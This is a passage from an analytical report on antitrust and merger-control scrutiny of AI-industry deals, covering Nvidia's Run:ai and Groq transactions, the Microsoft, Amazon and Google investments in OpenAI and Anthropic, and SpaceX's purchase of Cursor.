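The deal's collapse therefore did little to limit Nvidia's lead in AI chips, which owes more to its GPUs, to CUDA (the software that many AI developers write their programs for) and to the networking company Mellanox, which authorities let Nvidia buy in 2020. Any harm from these now falls mostly under the laws on abuse of dominance. France's competition authority has been investigating Nvidia for years and was almost finished in July 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*.

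### How Run:ai reached the European Commission

In 2024 Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, for about $700 million. Run:ai's software shares out work among a customer's AI chips so that fewer stand idle. The company's revenue was negligible, according to EU Reporter, so the purchase was far below the EU's turnover thresholds and also below Italy's.

Italy's competition authority has a call-in power, which lets it demand a filing for a deal that the usual thresholds miss. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the authority must see concrete risks to competition, and either the deal must meet one of the two Italian turnover thresholds or the companies must have a combined worldwide turnover of at least €5 billion. Nvidia's turnover alone was more than ten times that amount. Italy called in the purchase and then asked the Commission to review it under Article 22 of the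 EU Merger Regulation, which lets a member state refer a deal that is too small for the EU thresholds. Austria had used the same article when Apple bought Shazam.

On 31 October 2024 the Commission accepted the request to review Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, and on 20 December it cleared the purchase without conditions. It was concerned that Nvidia might make its chips work less well with software that competes with Run:ai's, but it concluded that customers would still have other products compatible with Nvidia's hardware. Run:ai had a small market share, and customers who disliked the new owner could switch to another supplier, which few of Arm's licensees could have done.

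### The Illumina ruling and Nvidia's appeal

Eight weeks before the Commission accepted Italy's request, the EU's highest court had limited the Commission's use of Article 22. The case was about Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, and its purchase of Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer and had no sales in Europe. Since 2021 the Commission had encouraged national authorities to refer deals like this even when their own laws gave them no right to review them. It reviewed Illumina's purchase after such a referral and blocked it in 2022.

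On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that a national authority can refer a deal to the Commission only if it could have reviewed the deal itself. According to the law firm Weil, the court reasoned that Article 22 exists to help countries without merger control and to spare companies several national reviews, and that companies must be able to tell easily which authority to approach. The ruling forced the Commission to withdraw its decisions against Illumina and led seven countries to withdraw their requests for a review of Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection AI.

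The judges did not say whether a call-in power is enough to give an authority the right to refer a merger, but the Commission assumes that it is. Nvidia sued in January 2025 to annul the Commission's acceptance of the Run:ai referral, although the Commission had cleared the deal. *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) summarises Nvidia's two arguments. The first is that Italy's power is so loosely defined and discretionary that a company cannot know in advance whether it will have to file, which is the uncertainty the Illumina ruling was meant to end. The second is that Italy's request came too late.

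At a hearing in March 2026, Nvidia's lawyers called the referral an "unlawful attempt" to extend the Commission's powers without new legislation (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*). Nvidia is contesting a review that it passed because it expects to make more purchases. The judges asked why it had not challenged the call-in before an Italian court (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*). The question points to a weakness in Nvidia's case, because if Italy lawfully had the power to review the deal, the referral seems to satisfy the wording of the Illumina ruling.

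The General Court had not ruled by mid-June 2026. Nine EU countries then had call-in powers and another 12 were expected to get them, according to Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*. The official, Geoffrey Gray of the Irish competition authority, feared that if Nvidia won, several countries would each have to review the same deal at different times. He also said that nearly all of the nine countries, apart from Italy, had called in only one merger, so the uncertainty Nvidia complains of is fairly rare, although a large technology company is more likely than most to face it.

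### The licence from Groq

Groq designs chips for inference, which means running trained AI models. Nvidia announced on 24 December 2025 that it had taken a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology, so Groq can still use it and license it to others. Groq's founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff moved to Nvidia. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the price as $17 billion, while several other reports give $20 billion.

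Investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion three months earlier, so Nvidia paid roughly two and a half to three times as much. A dominant company may pay such a premium to prevent competition. Suppose Nvidia earns 100 a year from inference chips, but would earn only 70 if Groq became a strong competitor that earned 10. Groq is worth 10 a year to its investors, but Nvidia would pay up to 30 a year to prevent the competition, even if it never used Groq's technology.

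Nvidia does use the technology, though. It announced an inference processor based on Groq's designs on 16 March 2026, less than three months after the deal. If Nvidia earns another 30 a year from the technology because it can sell to far more customers than Groq could, it would have a good reason to pay the same price. The premium shows that Groq was worth more to Nvidia than to Groq's own investors, but not which reason mattered more.

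### Why Nvidia filed nothing

American companies must notify the antitrust agencies when one of them acquires shares, similar ownership interests or assets above certain thresholds. The agencies treat an exclusive licence as a purchase of assets if even the licensor gives up the right to use the technology. A non-exclusive licence lets the licensor keep using the technology and license it to others, so it generally needs no filing, whatever its price. Hiring another company's employees doesn't need one either, since the company does not own them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told staff in December that Nvidia was not acquiring Groq as a company.

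European law may have the same gap. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* points out that neither a licence nor a round of hiring obviously counts as a "concentration", the EU's legal term for a merger. A call-in power wouldn't help in that case, because it lets an authority review smaller mergers but not other kinds of deal. British law is more flexible, and the CMA treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger in 2024 before clearing it.

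### The rule against avoiding a filing

Under section 801.90 of the US merger filing rules, which Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes in a letter to the agencies, any "device" that companies use to avoid filing "shall be disregarded". The duty to file then depends on the substance of the transaction.

The government therefore has to show that the companies chose a licence to avoid a filing, and that the deal would have needed a filing if they had described it accurately. As evidence of that purpose, it would look for emails or presentations that discuss the filing rules as a reason for choosing a licence. A tax benefit or the wish to avoid taking on a start-up's debts would be an innocent reason.

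Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical-equipment business in 2016 shows how the rule works. Toshiba sold the voting shares to a specially created company for a nominal sum, while Canon paid $6.1 billion for an option to take them over later. The US Department of Justice said the companies used this structure to avoid a filing. In 2019 they agreed to pay $2.5 million each, and Canon kept the business.

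A company that fails to make a required filing risks a civil penalty for each day of the violation, up to a daily maximum of $53,088 in 2025. Over the 346 days from Nvidia's announcement of the Groq deal to 5 December 2026, the maximum penalty would total about $18 million, or 0.1% of the lower reported price. If Nvidia expected a review to take a year and possibly end in a lawsuit, as with Arm, the penalty would hardly discourage it from risking not filing.

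Groq is a harder case than Canon, because Canon ended up with the whole business. Groq still exists, sells computing time on its chips and, according to The Next Web, has been raising $650 million to rebuild. The government would have to argue that the licence is exclusive in practice, because no other company would pay much for a chip design without the people who know how to develop it. *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA's $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, makes this point. The best evidence may be a December 2025 Axios report that about 90% of Groq's employees would join Nvidia and that Groq's shareholders would receive payments based on the $20 billion price, as shareholders usually do when they sell a company. Evidence that Groq had since licensed the designs to another chipmaker would help Nvidia.

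### The letters and the investigation

In January 2026, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, announced that the agency would examine deals in which large technology companies hire a start-up's team, as Nvidia did with Groq. On 4 February, Senator Elizabeth Warren and colleagues wrote to the Department of Justice and the FTC about the Groq deal and similar ones. In March, Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Huang that the deal seemed designed "to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators", as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s $20 Billion Groq Deal Queried by Warren, Blumenthal* (2026) reports.

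In September 2026 the New York Times reported that the Department of Justice was investigating whether Nvidia had structured its Groq deal to avoid a review. The department had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq* relays a Bloomberg report that the questions about Groq had become part of a wider investigation of Nvidia begun in 2024. Nvidia's spokesperson responded that the Groq story showed the American system promoting innovation, rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers. This defends the deal's outcome, but The Next Web notes that it hardly answers the question about its structure.

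The department could ask a court for a fine, but The Next Web thinks Nvidia is unlikely to be forced to undo the deal. The ban on harmful mergers is separate from the filing rule, so to undo the licence the government would need to show harm to competition and persuade a judge that a licence and job offers amount to an acquisition. Even if the government succeeded, the court could not order engineers to return to Groq.

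The clearest sign of harm so far involves OpenAI, which was reportedly considering Groq's chips for some inference work. According to Senator Warren's office, the talks ended after Nvidia's deal and OpenAI then bought more from Nvidia. But in January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy a large amount of computing power from Cerebras, another maker of inference chips, so the deal did not remove OpenAI's only alternative to Nvidia. An authority reviewing the deal beforehand would have asked how close a substitute Cerebras was for Groq.

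### Similar deals

Microsoft's deal with Inflection in 2024 was an early example of this type, and other companies have followed. The senators' February letter and The Next Web describe several:

| Deal | Reported price | What happened to the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | More than $14 billion, for a 49% stake | Google and other customers left, and it cut 200 jobs |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Cognition bought the rest of the company |
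| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion to $20 billion | Raising $650 million to rebuild |
| Nvidia and Poolside, 2026 | $6 billion | 109 employees moved to Nvidia |

Scale AI prepares training data for AI developers. Once Meta owned nearly half of Scale, Google, its largest customer, saw it as part of a competitor and cut ties. This is better evidence that customers react when a rival takes control of their supplier than anything the government presented about UnitedHealth. It also shows that customers can protect themselves if they have another supplier, as Google evidently did. Arm's customers would have had more trouble leaving if Nvidia had bought Arm.

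A pattern of such licences may make it easier to show that a company is avoiding the filing rules, since a single licence could have many explanations. Start-up founders and investors have a reason to defend these deals. A buyer that expects a long review may offer less or not bid at all, and some start-ups could then fail without any deal. But a licence that pays the founders and leaves most other employees behind does less than an ordinary purchase would for the people who took that risk.

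In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy outright Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open AI models, for about $12.93 billion, according to Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*. Nvidia's competitors depend on Hugging Face, as they do on Arm. AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon have invested in it, and developers use its software to run models on those companies' chips. A month later Teleborsa's *Nvidia, rumours* (2026) relayed reports that the Department of Justice was examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia an unfair advantage.

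## The investments of Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic

By the end of 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, and Google about $2.55 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to buy billions of dollars of computing power from these investors, which also develop competing AI models. None of the investors bought a whole company, so the CMA first had to decide whether the deals counted as mergers. It concluded that it could not review any of the three. It did review Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, and found that this would not harm competition.

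### When an investment counts as a merger

In UK law a deal is a merger only if one business gains a certain degree of influence over another. The CMA, in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), distinguishes three degrees:

| Degree | What the investor can do |
|---|---|
| Material influence | Sway the company's commercial policy, for example by blocking some decisions |
| Control of policy (de facto control) | Determine that policy without a majority of the votes |
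| Controlling interest | Outvote all the other shareholders |

An investor carries out a merger when it first reaches one of these degrees or, as Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* explains, when it moves up a degree. Putting in more money, however much, is not a merger if the investor stays at the same degree.

A shareholder with more than 25% of the votes can usually block major resolutions, which gives it material influence, but a board seat, a large loan or a supply contract may be enough. For example, an investor that supplies all of a developer's computing power can hint that new servers will arrive late unless the developer drops a competing product. WilmerHale's *UK Merger Control in 2024/25* (2025) also lists exclusive distribution agreements and restrictive research terms. The CMA found no material influence in Microsoft's deal with the French developer Mistral, where Microsoft held less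 than 1% of the shares and had no special voting rights.

The deal must also be large enough. Either the target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million (£70 million until the end of 2024), or the two businesses supply the same kind of product and together account for at least 25% of its UK supply. The CMA has four months to act after the deal closes or the facts become public.

The threshold for review is higher under European law, which lets the Commission review a deal only if it gives the buyer the possibility of lasting "decisive influence" over the target. A right to veto the budget or the choice of senior managers can be enough, but weaker material influence is not. In January 2024 the Commission said it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. That June its competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, announced that Microsoft had not gained lasting control.

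In the United States, the Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of a company's shares, whatever degree of control they give the buyer, unless the buyer holds them solely as an investment. But companies generally don't have to notify the antitrust agencies before buying shares without voting rights, the kind that Amazon and Google have taken in Anthropic.

### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection made Pi, a chatbot designed to be an emotionally intelligent companion. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, and paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring.

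The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) rejects Microsoft's argument that it had acquired only "bare assets", which any company can buy or hire on the open market. Microsoft pointed out that each employee had decided individually whether to move and that Inflection still owned Pi. The UK Supreme Court's test is whether a buyer gets more than it could by acquiring the same assets separately. Microsoft got a team with established projects and shared know-how, which carried on its consumer work inside Microsoft. Inflection needed help from these former employees to keep running. The CMA thought that hiring the team would have met the test even without the licence, because AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without the people who develop it.

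Sullivan & Cromwell's *UK Merger Control* (2024) calls this the first published decision by a competition authority on an "acquihire". The same reasoning would probably cover Nvidia's deal with Groq if the deal met one of the size tests.

Inflection's UK turnover was too small for the turnover test, so the CMA used the share-of-supply test. It counted visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and found that Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70%, of which Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points. Microsoft's share included ChatGPT because the CMA considered that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI, so Microsoft's minority investment in OpenAI helped bring the Inflection deal within the CMA's reach. Microsoft objected that the people it had hired had no market share, since they didn't own a chatbot. The CMA answered that it has wide discretion over what to measure.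 That discretion helps it catch unusual deals, but it also makes it hard for companies to know in advance whether they face a review. Nvidia makes the same complaint about the Italian call-in power.

The CMA cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection on 4 September 2024 because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, had failed to keep or increase its users, and rivals could easily copy Pi's features if customers came to value them. None of the business customers that had looked at Inflection's models saw a reason to prefer them.

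### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Amazon invested its first $4 billion in Anthropic between September 2023 and March 2024, through loans that can convert into non-voting shares. Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider, agreed to train models on Amazon's own chips, and offered its models through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. None of these arrangements was exclusive. Amazon also gained the right to advise Anthropic's managers on important business issues. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Amazon has the right to be told first of a possible change of control over Anthropic, so that it can make a counteroffer. This right could discourage other bidders, who would know that Amazon had time to outbid them.

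The trade association CCIA (2024), whose members include Amazon and Google, told the CMA that a minority stake without exclusivity could not give Amazon material influence. The CMA never decided that question. It dropped the case because Anthropic's UK turnover in its last financial year was below £70 million and it found no product of which the two companies together supplied 25% (*Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024).

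Anthropic's turnover was too low to meet the UK size tests, just as WhatsApp's was too low to meet the EU thresholds. Parliament has since added another test, which took effect in January 2025. A deal now also qualifies for review if one company has at least a 33% share of supply and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has some link to the UK. Under this test, the two companies don't have to supply the same product. Amazon's share of cloud infrastructure may be high enough for a similar investment to qualify today.

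The CMA did decide whether Google had influence over Anthropic, and *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) gives its reasons for finding none. Google had no votes or board seat, and other investors had the same or similar rights to advise Anthropic. Anthropic bought most of its computing power elsewhere or could do so, sold its models through several channels, and kept raising money from others. The companies' internal documents showed frequent contact, but mostly between engineers carrying out the contracts.

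Google had little power over Anthropic partly because Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider, yet the CMA had closed Amazon's case without deciding whether Amazon had such power. Google's advisory rights were set out in a private letter, first agreed in October 2022. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, during the Amazon inquiry, and could hardly have judged the influence they gave Google before then.

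### How close Microsoft came to controlling OpenAI

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and most of the board would be replaced. The CMA began to investigate the next month, suspecting that Microsoft had gone from having material influence over OpenAI to controlling its policy.

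Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since its first $1 billion investment in 2019. The admission did it little harm in the inquiry, because the four-month period for reviewing that investment had long passed. In 2019 the CMA had seen no reason to investigate, since OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK. An investor can therefore gain influence over a start-up that is too small to attract attention, and the period for review can end before that influence matters.

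The CMA decided that Microsoft had influenced Altman's return but had not driven events. The board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of his dismissal, and OpenAI's staff organised the petition for his return. Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI and could not appoint a director. It held an observer's seat on the parent's board only from December 2023 to July 2024.

Computing power was a stronger source of influence. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier for years, while OpenAI's demand grew rapidly. The CMA found that this allowed Microsoft to put significant pressure on OpenAI. The arrangement had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft did not have even material influence over it. In September 2024 it described how Microsoft could influence it through five critical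 inputs, and gave examples of Microsoft doing so.

On 21 January 2025 Microsoft announced that it had given up part of its exclusivity. It would have a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, so OpenAI had to offer it the business first but could go elsewhere if Microsoft didn't supply enough. OpenAI could also build capacity with others, mainly for research and training. That allowed OpenAI to start Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend $100 billion initially.

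The change lets OpenAI buy computing power elsewhere when Microsoft declines to supply it. Suppose OpenAI needs 100 units and Microsoft offers 60. Under full exclusivity, OpenAI has to manage with 60, so Microsoft can threaten to withhold the other 40. With a right of first refusal, OpenAI can buy the 40 from Oracle. Microsoft can still claim the business by supplying all 100, but it can no longer leave OpenAI short. Microsoft kept its full exclusivity over the computing behind OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models.

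The CMA concluded on 5 March 2025 that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control its policy. It relied particularly on the looser computing terms, and also cited OpenAI's new investors, its deal with Apple, and ChatGPT Enterprise, which was aimed at Microsoft's own business customers. Evidence for control included a 2023 case in which OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead.

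The CMA's conclusion is reasonable for March 2025, but the case for control was stronger when the inquiry began. The CMA judged the partnership as it stood at the time of the decision, so a company can avoid a finding of control by loosening its terms during an inquiry. That is a good result if the new terms last. Microsoft may also have had ordinary commercial reasons for the change, since OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft could easily supply.

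According to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and closed the next day. Critics cited in TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* suspected that government pressure for economic growth had influenced the outcome. The government had replaced the CMA's chair that January, but the inquiry's one-day length is weak evidence of such influence, because the CMA had already been collecting documents for 15 months. The CMA did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition, and it said its decision should not be read as an answer to that question.

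### What the contracts gave the investors

The fullest public account of the terms comes from the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based on documents that the agency ordered the five companies to hand over. It includes these publicly reported figures:

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
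| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to the second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic's commitments to buy computing from Amazon and Google were about as large as the investments they accompanied, or larger. The FTC's staff call this pattern "circular spending". A developer can pay for computing over several years and partly out of its sales, so the invested money may not all have gone straight back.

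If a cloud company invests 4 billion in a developer, which then spends 4 billion on its services, the cloud company gets its cash back as revenue. If those services cost 2.5 billion to provide, it has in effect paid 2.5 billion for a stake that would cost an ordinary investor 4 billion. The advantage disappears if the cloud company could have sold the same capacity to someone else at the same price, so it is greatest when a provider has spare capacity. The cloud company also takes less risk than an ordinary investor. One of the investors noted internally that if its partner failed, it could resell the servers' capacity or use it itself.

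At least one contract effectively prevented the developer from releasing a model on its own API before the model was available on the investor's cloud. It also barred the developer from offering a substantially better model directly. Such terms protect the cloud company from competition by its own supplier, but they also take away the developer's best means of winning customers.

The investors also received sensitive information. One could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. One planned to train its own models on the partner's outputs, and one regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. In the UnitedHealth case, the government struggled to prove that a company would want its rivals' data. Here the investors stated their purpose in their documents. However, the developers agreed to the exchange and got computing power, discounts and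 engineering help in return.

The contracts can also make it harder for a developer to change cloud providers. Amazon and Google offer the chips they design only through their own clouds, and software written for one kind of chip may not run on another, so a developer that adapts its models to Amazon's chips has to rework them before it can move. Free data transfer under the EU Data Act would help little with that work or with a commitment to spend billions over several years.

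The FTC's staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal or harmful, and they anonymized the companies' documents, so readers often can't tell which partnership a finding concerns. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chair three days after the report's release, partly dissented. His *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) stressed AI's promise for innovation and growth.

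### The deals since 2025

The partnerships have since become much larger and less exclusive. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised, which converted Microsoft's rights into a stake of about 27%. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Under British merger law the new stake did not in itself count as a merger, because Microsoft already had material influence over OpenAI and OpenAI's non-profit foundation still appointed the board.

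Investors now have ties to both developers, and the chipmakers have joined them:

| Company | Deals with OpenAI | Deals with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% stake; $250 billion cloud commitment (October 2025) | Up to $5 billion invested; $30 billion cloud commitment (November 2025) |
| Amazon | $38 billion cloud contract (November 2025); up to $50 billion invested (February 2026) | $8 billion committed by November 2024 |
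| Google | Cloud contract (2025) | Up to one million of Google's AI chips (October 2025) |
| Nvidia | $30 billion investment (February 2026) | Up to $10 billion invested (November 2025) |

In October 2025 AMD, instead of investing in OpenAI, gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at almost no cost if OpenAI bought enough AMD chips. The shares are in effect a discount on the chips, one that smaller developers are unlikely to get.

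Under the CMA's reasoning about Google and Anthropic, each additional investor makes it less likely that any one of them has material influence. But a stake can weaken competition even if the investor has no influence. Suppose a business customer would be equally profitable to Microsoft and OpenAI. If the customer chooses ChatGPT over Copilot, Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI offsets 27% of the profit it loses, so it has a little less reason to compete for the sale. A stake of 1% or 2% makes almost no difference.

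The CMA doesn't have to show that Microsoft controls OpenAI in its 2026 investigation of Microsoft's business software. If the investigation leads to a designation, Microsoft would have to report a purchase that gave it a majority of OpenAI, but not an investment as small as the one it made in Anthropic.

### Whether the money created rivals or dependants

Amazon responded to the CMA's decision by saying that its investment helps "to spur entry and competition" in AI, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. There is a good deal of truth in this. Google bought DeepMind outright in 2014 for a reported $500 million or more, and that team builds its Gemini models. Competing with Google required more money than most start-ups could raise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in 2024 that the models then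 in training cost close to $1 billion each, and expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic became two of Google's strongest competitors with funding from Microsoft and Amazon, and Google itself provided part of Anthropic's.

It is harder to judge whether the investors needed such restrictive terms. Exclusivity is valuable, so an investor that gives it up will probably ask for a larger stake or a higher price for computing. In 2019 Microsoft was risking $1 billion on a company with almost nothing to sell, so a ban on exclusive terms could have made OpenAI's first funding more expensive or prevented it.

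By 2023 the position had changed, and Anthropic raised billions from Amazon and Google without giving either exclusivity. It could bargain with each because it had the other. If an authority had limited Microsoft's exclusivity in January 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, OpenAI would probably still have received its funding, and companies on other clouds might have been able to use its models years earlier. Microsoft briefed the CMA that February, but the CMA decided not to investigate because Microsoft's degree of influence had not changed.

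## SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, completed its purchase of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, for $60 billion in shares. The purchase gave SpaceX many users and records of what they do. SpaceX already had huge data centres and its own AI models, called Grok, but few business customers. By the time the purchase closed, the two companies had been training models together for almost four months under a separate contract.

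### What Cursor sells

Cursor, made by the San Francisco start-up Anysphere, is a program that developers use to write software with AI. It began as a modified copy of VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026). It became popular partly because users could choose among models from competing companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Cursor buys access to those models and resells it to its customers.

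By February 2026, Cursor had annualized sales of $2 billion and 67% of Fortune 500 companies used it, according to The Next Web's *xAI told staff to stop mingling with Cursor employees*. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* gives a later figure of $4 billion a year. SpaceX therefore paid 15 to 30 times annual sales, a far higher multiple than Google paid for Fitbit and a far lower one than Facebook paid for WhatsApp.

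Anthropic, one of Cursor's main suppliers, became a competitor in February 2025 when it launched a coding tool, Claude Code. Sacra reports that Claude Code overtook Cursor in sales late that year, and that Cursor then made training its own model a priority. That model, Composer, is based on Kimi, which the Chinese company Moonshot publishes for anyone to use. Cursor trained Kimi further on data from its own users.

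According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company expected Grok to improve with the kind of data Cursor can record as developers work. If a developer asks for a function that sorts customer orders, rejects the first answer because it fails a test, and accepts the second after changing two lines, Cursor can record the request, both answers, the failure and the correction. Public code usually shows only the finished function.

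### How xAI became part of SpaceX

SpaceX acquired Grok only in February 2026, when it took over Musk's AI company xAI, which also owned the social network X. The all-share merger valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion.

American law exempts a merger from the filing requirement if the same person already controls both companies, because such a merger doesn't change who makes the decisions. For a corporation, control means holding shares with at least half the votes. Musk met this test at SpaceX, where he was due to hold about 82% of the votes even after the company sold new shares in June. At xAI he was chief executive and a director, but neither post counts as control under the exemption. It is not publicly clear whether he also held at least half of xAI's votes, and so whether the exemption covered its merger with SpaceX.

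Even if control of xAI stayed the same, the merger with SpaceX changed what xAI could afford. It could now buy Cursor with new SpaceX shares equal to roughly 3% of the company.

### The option to buy

According to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026), SpaceX announced on 21 April that it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' work together. The $10 billion consisted of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services under a computing agreement. The agreement gave Cursor access to SpaceX's AI chips and committed the two companies to improving Grok and other existing models together.

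SpaceX would owe $10 billion if it walked away, so buying Cursor would cost only $50 billion more than walking away. If SpaceX came to think Cursor was worth $55 billion, it would lose $5 billion by buying and $10 billion by walking away. The fee therefore made a purchase likely from the start.

In the United States, a company must file for merger review before it exercises an option to buy shares, but not when it obtains the option. A contract to share computing power and train a model together generally needs no filing either. SpaceX could therefore start working with Cursor's data in April without a merger review. SpaceX also had an ordinary business reason for this structure, since it was preparing to list its shares. The option only postponed the filing, unlike Nvidia's licence from Groq, which avoided one.

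| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | SpaceX takes over xAI |
| 21 April | SpaceX announces the option and the joint work with Cursor |
| May | xAI tells its staff to limit contact with Cursor |
| 16 June | SpaceX exercises the option, days after listing its shares |
| July | SpaceX releases Grok 4.5, developed with Cursor |
| 12 August | SpaceX releases Grok 4.6, also developed with Cursor |
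| 14 August | The purchase closes |

### Working together before clearance

Companies that plan to merge must remain independent until the waiting period ends. Combining their operations earlier is called gun-jumping. In May xAI's general counsel, James Burnham, told employees to limit their contact with Cursor's staff to what the joint project required. Cursor employees had already been working in xAI's offices for weeks. Under the new guidelines, xAI's engineers could share data and code with Cursor to train the joint model, but could not use Cursor's resources for anything else. Burnham also warned that investigators could subpoena their conversations.

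The penalties for gun-jumping are small for a company of SpaceX's size, though The Next Web describes them as steep. Three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million after the government accused them of breaking the waiting-period rule in a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. At the maximum daily penalty, a violation lasting from the April announcement until closing would cost a company about $6 million, or 0.01% of Cursor's price. Losing the deal because of a careless email was a much bigger risk for SpaceX.

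The guidelines allowed the companies to share the data that SpaceX most wanted, as long as they used it for the joint model. Autobound (2026), a sales-information service, relays a report that the developers of what appears to be Grok 4.6 trained it on anonymised records of work in Cursor. If that is right, SpaceX had used the data in a finished product before the purchase closed. An authority could have kept the companies separate by blocking the purchase in August, but it could not easily have removed the data's effect on Grok.

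### What is known about the review

The $60 billion purchase was far above the price at which companies of any size must file for merger review in the United States. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reports that regulators approved it on schedule, but gives no details of the review. Neither company has publicly said how the review ended or whether the agencies made a second request, a formal demand for more information that extends the waiting period.

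This silence is normal, because the law keeps merger filings confidential. The FTC publishes a notice when the agencies end a waiting period early (*Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period*, 2026), but not when the period expires. Expiry doesn't mean the agencies approve of a deal. Bloomberg Law's *Paramount Says Regulatory Waiting Period for Warner Bid Ends* (2026) notes that the Department of Justice has sued to block mergers after the period ended.

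SpaceX closed the purchase 59 days after exercising the option, about twice the usual 30-day waiting period. On 7 August federal reviews were close to completion but not finished, according to SatNews (2026). The companies may have filed late, or withdrawn and resubmitted their filing, which is a common way to give officials another 30 days. A second request is possible but less likely, because companies usually need months to answer one.

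A smaller deal received more scrutiny that summer. The quantum-computing company IonQ agreed to pay $1.8 billion for SkyWater, which makes chips for quantum computers. According to WilmerHale's *The FTC's Decision to Close Its Investigation in IonQ/SkyWater* (2026), the FTC made a second request because of concerns about the supply relationship. It closed the investigation on 31 July because its only two commissioners disagreed and a tied vote is not enough to bring a challenge. SkyWater offers specialised manufacturing that other quantum-computer makers might need, whereas no AI developer needs Cursor to make its models.

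There is no public sign that an authority outside the United States examined the Cursor purchase. The deal may well have fallen below the main EU thresholds. Cursor's annualized sales were about $1.2 billion by the end of 2025, but its full-year sales were lower. If they were about $600 million, almost half would have had to come from the EU to meet the main test's €250 million requirement. A national authority with a call-in power might have asked for a review, as Italy did with Run:ai. The CMA has a four-month period that runs until mid-December 2026, so it could still open a case if the purchase met one of its size tests.

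### What SpaceX could learn from Cursor's data

A competition authority could have objected that SpaceX would learn from Cursor's data how its rivals' models perform. If Cursor's users accept 60% of one model's suggestions for database work and 40% of Grok's, SpaceX learns that Grok is weaker at that work. SpaceX might also want to train Grok on the rival's better answers, although AI developers' terms commonly forbid this.

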